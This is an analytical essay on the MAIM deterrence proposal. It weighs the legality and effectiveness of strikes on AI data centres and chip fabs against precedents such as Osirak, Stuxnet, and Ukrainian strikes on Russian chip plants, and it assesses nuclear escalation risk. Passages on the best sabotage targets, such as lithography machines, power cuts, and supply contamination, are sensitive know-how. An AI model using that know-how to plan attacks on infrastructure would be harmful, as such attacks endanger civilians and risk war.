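Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They add that a red line need not be precise. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

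But unlike a blackout, which is public and sudden, AI research happens inside a company and can be automated one task at a time, so outsiders would struggle to tell when people had stopped directing it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis also objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months or years, which would leave time to act. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so a government would be risking war on the basis of a forecast.

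### Would sabotage work, and would it deter?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that developers could spread training over many sites, move it after an attack or rebuild what they lost. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published on 13 March 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

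Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, and that a developer who protected itself against all this would fall behind. They make a convincing case that force could delay a project. A saboteur can spoil one training run without destroying every data centre, but would have to keep succeeding for years to stop a determined superpower for good.

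The threat may also be hard to believe because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, the target can threaten to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because the attack itself stops the project. This answer doesn't address part of the objection, since the saboteur still has to fear retaliation by its victim. Secrecy would reduce that fear, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn the developer that worse will follow, and it can't do that if the developer mistakes it for a bug.

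Rehman and colleagues raise a separate doubt about deterrence. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still steer developers away from the riskiest methods and make them spend money on protection. A state that refused all talks would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they are more about delay and better information than deterrence.

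### Does MAIM make war more likely?

Rehman and colleagues warn that two rivals watching each other for an unclear danger could end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is built around a first strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the risk of attack to the AI race itself. They argue that a state that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider attacking even if no one had written about MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives it milder options than war. They also reject the complaint that the threats are coercive, because they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression.

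Much depends on whether threats make developers more open or more secretive. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening American AI facilities, the opposite of what MAIM requires. He would combine this with mutual promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and stronger protection for society. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over a race.

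Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so a rival would never face a single moment when it must attack or submit. If recursive self-improvement gave one side a sudden lead, promises not to attack would be hard to keep. The plan is also designed for the United States and China, and would do little to enforce a rule on Iran.

### When the target is a weaker state

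Hendrycks and colleagues group "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors, whom they consider too unpredictable to deter. They do not rely on MAIM to restrain these states, and would use export controls and location checks to keep AI chips from rogue actors. For North Korea, then, they mostly propose the chip controls already described.

The lack of a mutual threat is a better reason than irrationality for treating weaker states differently. The United States could destroy an Iranian data centre, but Iran would find it much harder to stop an American project, so Iran would be giving up its own AI programme without getting any restraint from Washington in return. Irrationality is a doubtful reason, since governments under heavy sanctions can still calculate what helps them survive. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which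 is a closer match for this case than for a standoff between equals.

Some of the premises are easier to satisfy in Iran's case. Iran has few sites that could hold a large AI cluster, so an attacker would not have to hit hundreds of targets. But a small project is harder to detect, and the case for attacking it is weaker because ten thousand H100s would give Iran no prospect of dominating countries that have millions of AI chips.

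Using force against weaker states makes more sense as part of a general halt than as a way for the leading states to keep their lead. Once the leading states have stopped their own development, a secret project could catch up, and anyone who fears loss of control would worry about it whichever country ran it.

Russia is hard to class with the pariahs because it is a large nuclear power with a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might itself start a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best models.

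Between superpowers, building data centres far from cities protects civilians, but a weaker state that expects only to be a target may think it makes an enemy's attack easier.

### A data centre or a fab?

MAIM's ladder includes physical attacks on data centres and their power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues mention chip plants only as places where insiders could tamper with production. Such tampering could be very effective. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step process, lowering the success rate of each step from 99.99 to 99.9 percent would cut the yield from about 90 to 37 percent, and the plant's engineers might blame themselves.

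The best target depends partly on how fast the state can replace its chips. If an attack destroyed 20,000 chips, the small plant imagined earlier, which makes 216,000 working chips a year, could replace them in about five weeks. A state that depended on smuggling at the rate suggested by Russia's imports through India would need about 11 months. Bombing only the data centre would achieve little against a state with its own AI chip plant, but destroying the plant's lithography machines could stop production for years.

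But an attacker would have to act on much weaker evidence. A fab takes years to build and bring to a good yield, so a strike during construction might come five years before anyone could train a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the plant will make AI chips in quantity, a 50 percent chance that the state will then use them for a forbidden training run, and a 30 percent chance that the run will produce something dangerous. The overall probability is

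0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 4.5 percent

If the same chips were already running the forbidden job in a data centre, the probability would be 30 percent. With *s* and *w* unchanged, the disaster would have to be more than 4.4 times as bad as the war to justify bombing the fab, but more than about 0.7 times as bad to justify bombing the data centre.

Waiting also gives governments time to try other measures, such as cutting off supplies to the unfinished plant, and to learn more about its purpose. But if they wait until the fab is working, destroying it does nothing about the chips that have already left. Bombing it at that stage could also poison people nearby, since many fabs store toxic gases such as arsine.

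For now, this choice is largely hypothetical, because Iran, North Korea and Russia have no known plant that could make advanced AI chips.

### Does the UN Charter allow it?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM because the International Court of Justice (ICJ) advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. If bombing a data centre is illegal, openly threatening to bomb one is too.

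Lawyers and governments disagree about how early self-defence can begin:

| View | When a state may use force | What it would permit against an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Once an armed attack has begun | Nothing while the project is only in development |
| Anticipatory | When an attack is imminent | A strike if the owner is about to attack with the AI |
| Preventive | Earlier, if waiting is too dangerous | Possibly a strike on a data centre or fab |

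The view that a state may defend itself before it is attacked goes back to the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming". In 2002 the United States argued for a looser test, because hostile states might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. Article XII of MIRI's draft makes a similar argument about the speed and scale of AI threats.

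Most legal authority is against the preventive view. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. In 2004 an expert panel convened by the UN secretary-general accepted force against an imminent attack but said that states should take the case for preventive action to the Council. It reasoned that if one state may strike early on its own judgement, all states may. Some governments still claim wider rights. The United States, for example, justified its bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as collective self-defence of Israel.

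Even under a broad definition, a chip plant would rarely count as an imminent threat. In 2017 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed a test that considers, among other things, whether there will be a later chance to prevent the attack. A state would have many later chances to prevent an attack that depended on an unfinished plant.

A state that accidentally loses control of an AI has not launched an armed attack, so self-defence is a poor justification for using force against it. The plea of necessity fits better because it can excuse an otherwise unlawful act that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. But necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them.

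A 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice also weighs against Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that pursuing dominance through AI can be considered an act of war. In Nicaragua v. United States, the court held that no rule limits a state's armaments except rules that the state has accepted. If a state may build up its weapons, it is hard to see why building a data centre would count as an armed attack.

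The Security Council could provide a much firmer legal basis. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, which MIRI cites as a precedent, it can authorise force against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack. Authorisation needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia would veto an attack on itself, and Russia or China would probably veto one on Iran or North Korea. The Council imposed sanctions over both countries' nuclear programmes but never authorised force to stop them.

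A treaty among willing states could not replace the Council's permission, because Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. Members of MIRI's agreement might be able to consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, although lawyers dispute how far such consent can go, but they could not consent on behalf of Iran. If a strike on an Iranian data centre was an unlawful armed attack, Iran would have the right to use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence, and the members' promise not to retaliate would not bind it.

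## What past attacks on technical programmes achieved

There is no public evidence that any government has bombed a data centre or chip plant to enforce a rule on AI. Countries at war have recently hit data centres and several Russian chip plants, but for other reasons. The best guide to what such an attack would achieve is the record of attacks on nuclear programmes, which, like chipmaking, depend on rare equipment, foreign suppliers and skilled staff.

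| Target | Means | Delay | Rebuilding | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Eight Israeli F-16s | Disputed | France declined to rebuild it; Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment | None against Israel at the time |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft | The project apparently ended | None known | None |
| Natanz centrifuges, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Stuxnet, a computer worm | Disputed, at most about two years | Iran replaced the broken machines within months | American officials blamed Iran for later cyberattacks on US banks |
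| Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Israeli air campaign, American bombers and cruise missiles | A few months to two years | Hard to establish without inspections | Hundreds of missiles at Israel, 14 at an American base in Qatar |
| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | A much wider American and Israeli air war | No reliable public estimate | Unclear | Missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states |

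### Osirak

Israel tried sabotage before it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. The political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that Israeli agents used explosives to damage the two reactor cores at a French factory in April 1979. Two years later, Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating.

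Whether this delayed an Iraqi bomb depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated 1 kg a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. A bomb needs at least about 5 kg, so making enough plutonium for the first one would have taken five years on the American estimate and seven and a half months on the Israeli one.

Iraq would also have had to hide the work from international inspectors and from French technicians who were always at the site. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. Reiter concludes that the French would have noticed and cut off the fuel.

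After the attack, the Iraqi programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to Reiter. These figures come from two Iraqi nuclear scientists, Jafar Dhia Jafar and Khidhir Hamza. Several people who knew the programme accuse Hamza of exaggerating. Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which gave it another reason to want a bomb.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak*, using several new Iraqi sources. She found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A USC Dornsife article quotes her describing Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized".

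Defenders of the attack reply that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved very difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. An American intelligence assessment from August 1981, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), said the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily "by limiting its access to material and technological assistance". Much of the delay therefore came from Iraq's reduced access to foreign suppliers. France never rebuilt the reactor, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for it.

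Iraq's new programme was also harder to monitor. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while its scientists worked elsewhere in secret. According to Reiter, the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion, so that the structure could be repaired quickly. A government that lost a data centre could use all these methods. They would be less useful for a fab, because its clean rooms are expensive and difficult to spread over many sites.

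### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel's attack on Syria's reactor is the clearest success. Syria cleared away the remains, and no public evidence shows that it built another. Israel didn't admit to the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating. Syria had also relied on North Korean help, according to American intelligence, and could not easily have replaced the reactor alone. But civil war broke out less than four years after the attack, so nobody can say whether Syria would have tried again.

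Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium by changing their speed and hiding the change from the operators. It sped up rotors that normally turned 1,064 times a second to 1,410, and at other times slowed them almost to a stop. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009.

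American officials later told The New York Times that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. This estimate seems too high, because Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. It could be right only if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster.

An attack like Stuxnet could ruin a fab's yield, as in the earlier example of insider tampering. But Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers around the world. Security researchers found it and published how it worked, so Iran learned why its machines had failed.

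### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and air defences for 12 days, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. American aircraft dropped 14 bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. According to a leaked early American intelligence assessment, the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon soon afterwards estimated the delay at one to two years.

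Outsiders could not settle the question, because Iran responded to the attack by suspending cooperation with international inspectors in July. The inspectors had been the best source of information about what was left after the attack destroyed much of the equipment. They could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

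Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, so the first campaign had not satisfied them for long. The second war does not prove that Iran had rebuilt its nuclear programme, because the attackers' aims now went well beyond it. If a ten-year halt to AI development needed an attack every eight months, the enforcing states would have to carry out 15 attacks.

### What the statistics show

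In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann calls attacks on nuclear facilities "relatively rare". For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), he and Sarah Kreps collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and tested what made an attack more likely.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme when they believe that state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. If the same is true of AI, threatening to retaliate would do little to protect Iran from a government that saw an Iranian data centre as a grave danger.

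Other researchers have since rerun Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and obtained the same result for past violent conflict between the two states. The estimated effect is 2.84, with a standard error of 1.01, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

2.84 ± 1.96 × 1.01 ≈ 0.9 to 4.8

The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is very uncertain. Reanalysing the same data cannot show whether the pattern holds in new cases.

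That study explains when states attack. In later research, the same two political scientists examined whether attacks work by comparing the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attacker missed or did not know where the important sites were. Attacks worked best long before the target could build a bomb, which is also when international law offers the least justification for them, and the same would be true of attacks on a half-built fab.

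Even 16 attacks is a generous count, because many took place in the middle of wars. Braut-Hegghammer's brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), finds arguably only three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme: Osirak, Al Kibar and the sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43. Suppose that all three had clearly worked. If attacks succeeded only 37 percent of the time, three successes in a row would still happen with probability

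0.37^3 ≈ 5 percent

A method that usually fails could therefore still succeed in three cases out of three. Attackers also choose targets they expect to destroy, so results would probably be worse if states attacked every suspected programme.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state at an early stage may give up because rebuilding seems too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and may become more determined. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both Syria and Iran. By the same reasoning, an attack would do the most lasting damage to a first chip plant in Iran or North Korea and the least to China's large industry.

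### Electronics and data centres in the Iran wars

| Target | What happened | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Shiraz Electronics Industries, Iran, June 2025 | Israel struck this military electronics maker | How much production Iran lost, and for how long |
| Sharif University's data centre, Iran, April 2026 | An attack damaged the building that housed Iran's AI platform | Whether the AI platform was the intended target |
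| Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026 | Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain | Whether the sites did any work for the American military |

The company attacked in Shiraz belongs to Iran's defence ministry and makes radar and missile electronics. The attack therefore fits Israel's wider campaign against Iranian weapons production, and AI need not have been the reason.

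The attack at Sharif University is more ambiguous. It hit computers that trained and ran AI models, but the attacker could have chosen the university for its alleged links to weapons programmes, over which the European Union sanctioned it in 2012. Officials exhibited the platform again in November, by which time they may have repaired the data centre or moved the software to other machines.

Amazon said the drone attacks damaged buildings, interrupted power and started fires, and that the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Banks and other customers lost services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to its data centres in other regions. Iranian media said the sites supported the enemy's military activities. Amazon sells cloud services to the US armed forces, but that does not show that these buildings were used for military work.

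The attack showed that cheap drones can disable a large commercial data centre. It also showed how a customer can limit the damage, since a developer that keeps copies of its model in another country loses computing power in an attack, but not the model. A state under sanctions has fewer places to move its work, so losing one data centre would hurt it more than it would hurt an Amazon customer.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian chip plants

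Ukraine's attacks on Russian microelectronics plants are the closest precedent for bombing fabs in a nuclear-armed state. Their declared purpose is to reduce Russia's production of missiles and other weapons.

On 10 March 2026 Ukraine fired British-made Storm Shadow missiles at Bryansk, about 105 km from the border. The regional governor said that at least six civilians had died and 37 were injured, but did not say what the missiles had hit, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*Kremlin*, 2026). Ukraine said it had struck an important missile-electronics plant. The news outlet ASTRA identified the site from eyewitness footage as Kremniy El, according to UNN's *In Russia, the "Kremniy El Group" plant*. The company makes integrated circuits, transistors and power modules, and supplies parts for Iskander missiles and air-defence systems.

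The extent of the damage is less certain, because most of the details come from Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, Ukraine's General Staff said that fire spread over about 1,000 square metres of the production building and destroyed the roof. A store of components also burned. The General Staff expected the plant to resume work in about six months. 24 Kanal, another Ukrainian outlet, reported that the plant had been destroyed.

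The March strike probably did not destroy the Kremniy El chip plant in Bryansk. ATESH, a pro-Ukrainian partisan group, reported emergency work to restore production, according to UNN's *After the strike on "Kremniy El" in Bryansk* (2026). Ukraine hit the plant again on 7 July, 119 days after the March strike, according to the Ukrainian site Glavnoe. It presumably thought the plant was working or soon could be. A Ukrainian analyst claims in Dagens' *Ukrainian strike hits Russian chip plant tied to missile production* that Ukraine had attacked the plant six or seven times before March, mostly with drones. If so, those earlier attacks had not permanently stopped production.

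On 22 June 2026, Ukrainian cruise missiles hit a factory in the Russian city of Voronezh. *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (The Moscow Times, 2026) identified it as the Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant. The regional governor acknowledged severe damage to the building, at least five deaths and dozens of injuries. The strike also damaged nearby homes. TechNews, a Taiwanese site, reports that the plant makes parts for cruise missiles and is on Taiwan's sanctions list. It expects the plant to struggle to resume production.

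The evidence from Zelenograd, home of Angstrem and Mikron, is less consistent. After a drone attack in May 2026, the CyberBoroshno group examined satellite images and reported damage to Angstrem's main workshop and water treatment area, according to 24 Kanal. The news site Glavcom placed the fire in the neighbouring Elma technology park. Both could be right, but the satellite analysis is better evidence of damage to the plant than early videos of a fire.

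The damaged workshop could produce up to about 80,000 small wafers a year. A second workshop for larger wafers appeared untouched. An attacker who wants to stop a plant's best production line therefore has to know which building it is in.

Mikron has been harder to reach. 24 Kanal says that Ukraine attacked it with drones in May and July 2025 without result, and attributes the failures to Moscow's dense air defences. Ukraine may also have attacked Proton, an electronics factory in the Oryol region, on 23 October 2026. Meduza's *Missile attack on Russia’s Oryol region may have targeted Proton* (2026) cites Ukrainian monitoring channels for this, but the target remains unconfirmed.

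After the attack on Bryansk, the Kremlin accused British specialists of helping to launch the missiles and said it would take Britain's role "into account". Russia has not answered any of these attacks with nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war, so this is weak evidence of how Russia would respond to a surprise attack in peacetime.

### How easily a fab breaks

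A fab can lose weeks of production without being bombed, because its wafers need constant, precise conditions. When the power fails, fans stop removing dust, vacuum pumps lose pressure and furnaces cool mid-step. This may ruin the wafers inside even if every machine survives.

| Accident | Cause | Reported loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, 2018 | Half-hour power cut | About 50,000 to 60,000 wafers | Within days |
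| Toshiba Memory and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, 2019 | 13-minute power cut | About 6 exabytes of memory for Western Digital alone | About a month |
| TSMC, Tainan, 2019 | Faulty photoresist | About $550 million in sales for the quarter | Mostly made up in the next quarter |
| Samsung, Austin, 2021 | Power cut during a winter storm | About 71,000 wafers | About six weeks |
| Renesas, Naka, 2021 | Fire over 600 square metres | 23 machines | About 14 weeks |
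| TSMC, Taiwan, 2024 | Major earthquake | About $90 million | More than 70 percent of machines within ten hours |

These accidents show that half-finished chips are much more fragile than the plant that makes them. The April 2024 earthquake was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, yet TSMC had most of its machines running again within a day. Its buildings are designed for earthquakes, and it has excellent engineers and suppliers nearby.

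The small plant in the earlier example finishes 1,000 wafers a month, so with a three-month process it has about 3,000 in progress at any time. If a power cut or contamination ruined them all, the state would lose

3,000 × 60 × 0.3 = 54,000 working chips

Cutting the plant's power could be a useful way to gain a few months with less violence than bombing. The plant would lose a quarter of its annual output but would still be there afterwards. A state that expected such an attack would install generators and batteries.

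Contamination would be harder to trace. In 2019, TSMC discovered bad photoresist from an established supplier only after it had affected many wafers. A saboteur who could alter a chemical before delivery might ruin chips for weeks while engineers looked for the cause. But the engineers would eventually test their materials, and could then change supplier if another would sell to them.

### Why the delay depends on export controls

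The Renesas fire burned a smaller area than the attack on Kremniy El, but the company still needed 14 weeks to return to full production, with help from Japanese toolmakers and their engineers. Ukraine's estimate of six months for Kremniy El is therefore plausible, though the second attack suggests that Russia may have made faster progress.

The time needed to reopen a fab depends on three things. Let *B* be the time to repair the building, *M* the time to replace the slowest essential machine and *Q* the time to adjust the restored process until its chips are good enough. If builders work while the state waits for the machine, then

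delay = max(*B*, *M*) + *Q*

Suppose that the building takes four months to repair and the final adjustments take three:

| What happened to the machines | *M* | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| They survived | 0 | 7 months |
| A supplier replaces the lithography machine in a year | 12 months | 15 months |
| The state needs five years to smuggle or build one | 60 months | 63 months |

The same bombing causes more than four times as much delay when nobody will replace the lithography machine. The best target in a fab is therefore the equipment that the state cannot buy again. Destroying only the building achieves much less, and if the owner can order new machines, an attack mostly leads to replacement purchases.

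The plants that Ukraine hit make fairly simple chips, so their machines should be easier to replace than those in a 7 nm plant. Russia can use old foreign equipment, and its own 350 nm lithography machine might be good enough for some products. It has no such substitute for 7 nm machines. CyberBoroshno's analysts think a 28 nm line planned for Zelenograd probably won't start before 2030–2035, because Russia can't buy modern lithography machines and the Chinese equivalents are still in testing. Sanctions alone have already delayed that line longer than the General Staff expected missiles to delay production at Kremniy El.

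China could undo much of the delay from an attack by supplying a replacement machine within a year, which would turn the third case in the table into the second. The attacked state could also keep spare machines at another site, although this would be expensive for lithography equipment. An attacker would then have to find the spares as well as the working plant.

### What bombs leave behind

Most of the staff usually survive an attack on a plant. In Voronezh, the governor said most employees had reached the shelter in time. Survivors still know how to run the process, so a second plant would take less time to get running.

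In the earlier yield model, reducing defects raised the share of working H100-sized chips from under 2 percent to 44 percent. If engineers had learned to do this before an attack and could get similar machines afterwards, their second plant could start with more than 20 times the first one's initial yield. In practice the advantage would be smaller, because each machine behaves a little differently and needs its own adjustments.

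Some governments have tried to remove technical knowledge by killing scientists. Several Iranian nuclear scientists were murdered between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran's enrichment programme kept growing despite the killings, which suggests that Iran had enough trained people to replace them. Engineers at a chip plant are also civilians, and working there does not normally make them legitimate targets under the laws of war.

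Designs and process instructions are even harder to destroy than a workforce, since a copy fits on a disk. Chips that have already left the plant would also survive an attack on it. Two years of production at the rate in the example would yield about 432,000 working chips, which the state could keep using for years.

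## How a strike could lead to nuclear, chemical or biological use

A state that lost a data centre or chip plant to an air strike would probably retaliate with missiles or drones, as Iran did in 2025 and 2026, or not retaliate at all, like Syria in 2007. Nuclear, chemical or biological retaliation is much less likely, but it could kill far more people than the strike. The danger varies greatly by state. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads and North Korea has dozens, while there is no public evidence that Iran has any.

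### From a limited strike to a mass-casualty weapon

If American aircraft bombed a hidden AI data centre near Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, the strike could lead to a nuclear explosion in at least five ways.

North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, might retaliate deliberately. Even if he knew that the Americans had destroyed only a data centre, he might order a nuclear strike on an airbase in South Korea to show that bombing his country brings severe retaliation. This is unlikely, because he would be risking his life and his government over the loss of one building.

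Kim might also mistake a strike on a data centre for an attempt to kill him or destroy his missiles. Attackers usually begin by destroying radars and jamming communications, whatever the main target. His officers would see aircraft approaching the capital as their screens went blank, and they would have minutes to guess the target. If they wrongly assumed it was only a data centre, Kim or his missiles could be destroyed before they responded.

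Delegated launch authority makes such a mistake more dangerous. A leader who fears sudden death may, in peacetime, authorise commanders to launch if they lose contact with him. If a bomb then cuts a communications cable, a commander cannot tell whether the leader is dead or the line is broken.

A leader may also launch because he expects the next wave of bombers to destroy his weapons. This pressure is greatest when the arsenal is small. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each weapon, independently of the others, the chance of destroying an arsenal of two is 0.95^2, or about 90 percent. For 80 weapons it is 0.95^80, or less than 2 percent. The owner of 80 weapons can wait more safely, but the attacker is also very unlikely to disarm him.

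Finally, an ally could enter the war. If Russia sent aircraft or air-defence crews to help North Korea and American forces killed Russian personnel, a raid on one building would turn into a conflict between the two largest nuclear powers.

### Russia's 2024 doctrine

Russia has about 4,300 warheads available to its armed forces, by the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 estimate. President Putin approved the current policy on using them in November 2024, as Ukraine was striking the Bryansk region with longer-range American missiles, according to the Belfer Center. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible:

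- Russia has reliable data that someone has launched ballistic missiles at its territory or its allies'.
- An adversary uses nuclear, chemical or biological weapons against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad.
- An adversary's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a Russian nuclear response.
- A conventional attack on Russia or Belarus creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity.
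- Russia has reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have crossed its border in a massive attack.

Russia's president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and nothing in the doctrine obliges him to do so. The threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack is lower than before. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes that the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state".

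A few cruise missiles aimed at one chip plant would not clearly meet any of these conditions. But the method of attack could matter more than the target. Ballistic missiles would meet one condition whatever they were aimed at, and a raid on dozens of data centres could look like a massive air attack. A data centre might also be used by the nuclear forces without the attacker knowing. The United States could not easily avoid blame by leaving the bombing to another state, because Russia treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

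In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged strategic bombers, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. The attack arguably met Russia's conditions for nuclear use, but Russia answered with conventional weapons, so the conditions are a poor guide to what it will do. However, Russian leaders would have more to fear from an American raid of the same size, because the United States, unlike Ukraine, can destroy the Russian state.

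Russia also inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which is meant to let surviving officers launch a nuclear strike after the leadership is dead. The details are secret, but by most accounts it requires signs of nuclear explosions on Russian soil, so a conventional strike on a data centre should not activate it.

### North Korea's nuclear law

North Korea has looser rules. A September 2022 law allows nuclear use in five situations, which Radio Free Asia's *North Korea's Kim Jong Un vows to never give up nuclear weapons* summarises. Three involve attacks on the leadership or strategic targets, including conventional attacks and attacks that are only imminent. The other two are the need to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, and a catastrophic threat to the state. A partial translation in CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists a "lethal military attack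 on important strategic targets" among the situations.

North Korea could plausibly put an AI data centre in that category. Article 24 of its constitution calls scientific and technological capability the state's most important strategic resource, according to the unofficial translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* (2026). The vagueness is probably deliberate. Chad O'Carroll, founder of NK News, imagines it is meant to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over more kinds of action, according to Inquirer's *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*.

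In North Korea's nuclear law, the clause that makes a limited strike most dangerous covers attacks on the command system. If an attack by hostile forces endangers that system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The launch might still need human approval. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear law* reports that the analyst Ankit Panda thinks the wording may mean that a senior official would authorise the launch if Kim were killed.

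Since March 2026 the constitution has also let Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to a command body. In *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin calls the change a likely response to the American capture of Venezuela's president in January and the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the clause on automatic launch predates both events by more than three years. Outsiders do not know whether Kim has delegated this authority, or how much evidence an officer would need before launching.

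*North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that North Korea had 60 to 100 nuclear weapons as of July 2026 and was producing enough material for 7 to 18 more a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had assembled about 50 and had material for up to 40 more. These figures are compatible if Han's includes weapons that North Korea could make but has not yet assembled. All of them depend on guesses about secret plants, because international inspectors have not worked in the country since 2009.

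Han reports that North Korean forces practise tactical nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts in South Korea. An airbase that launched the raid on the data centre would be an obvious target.

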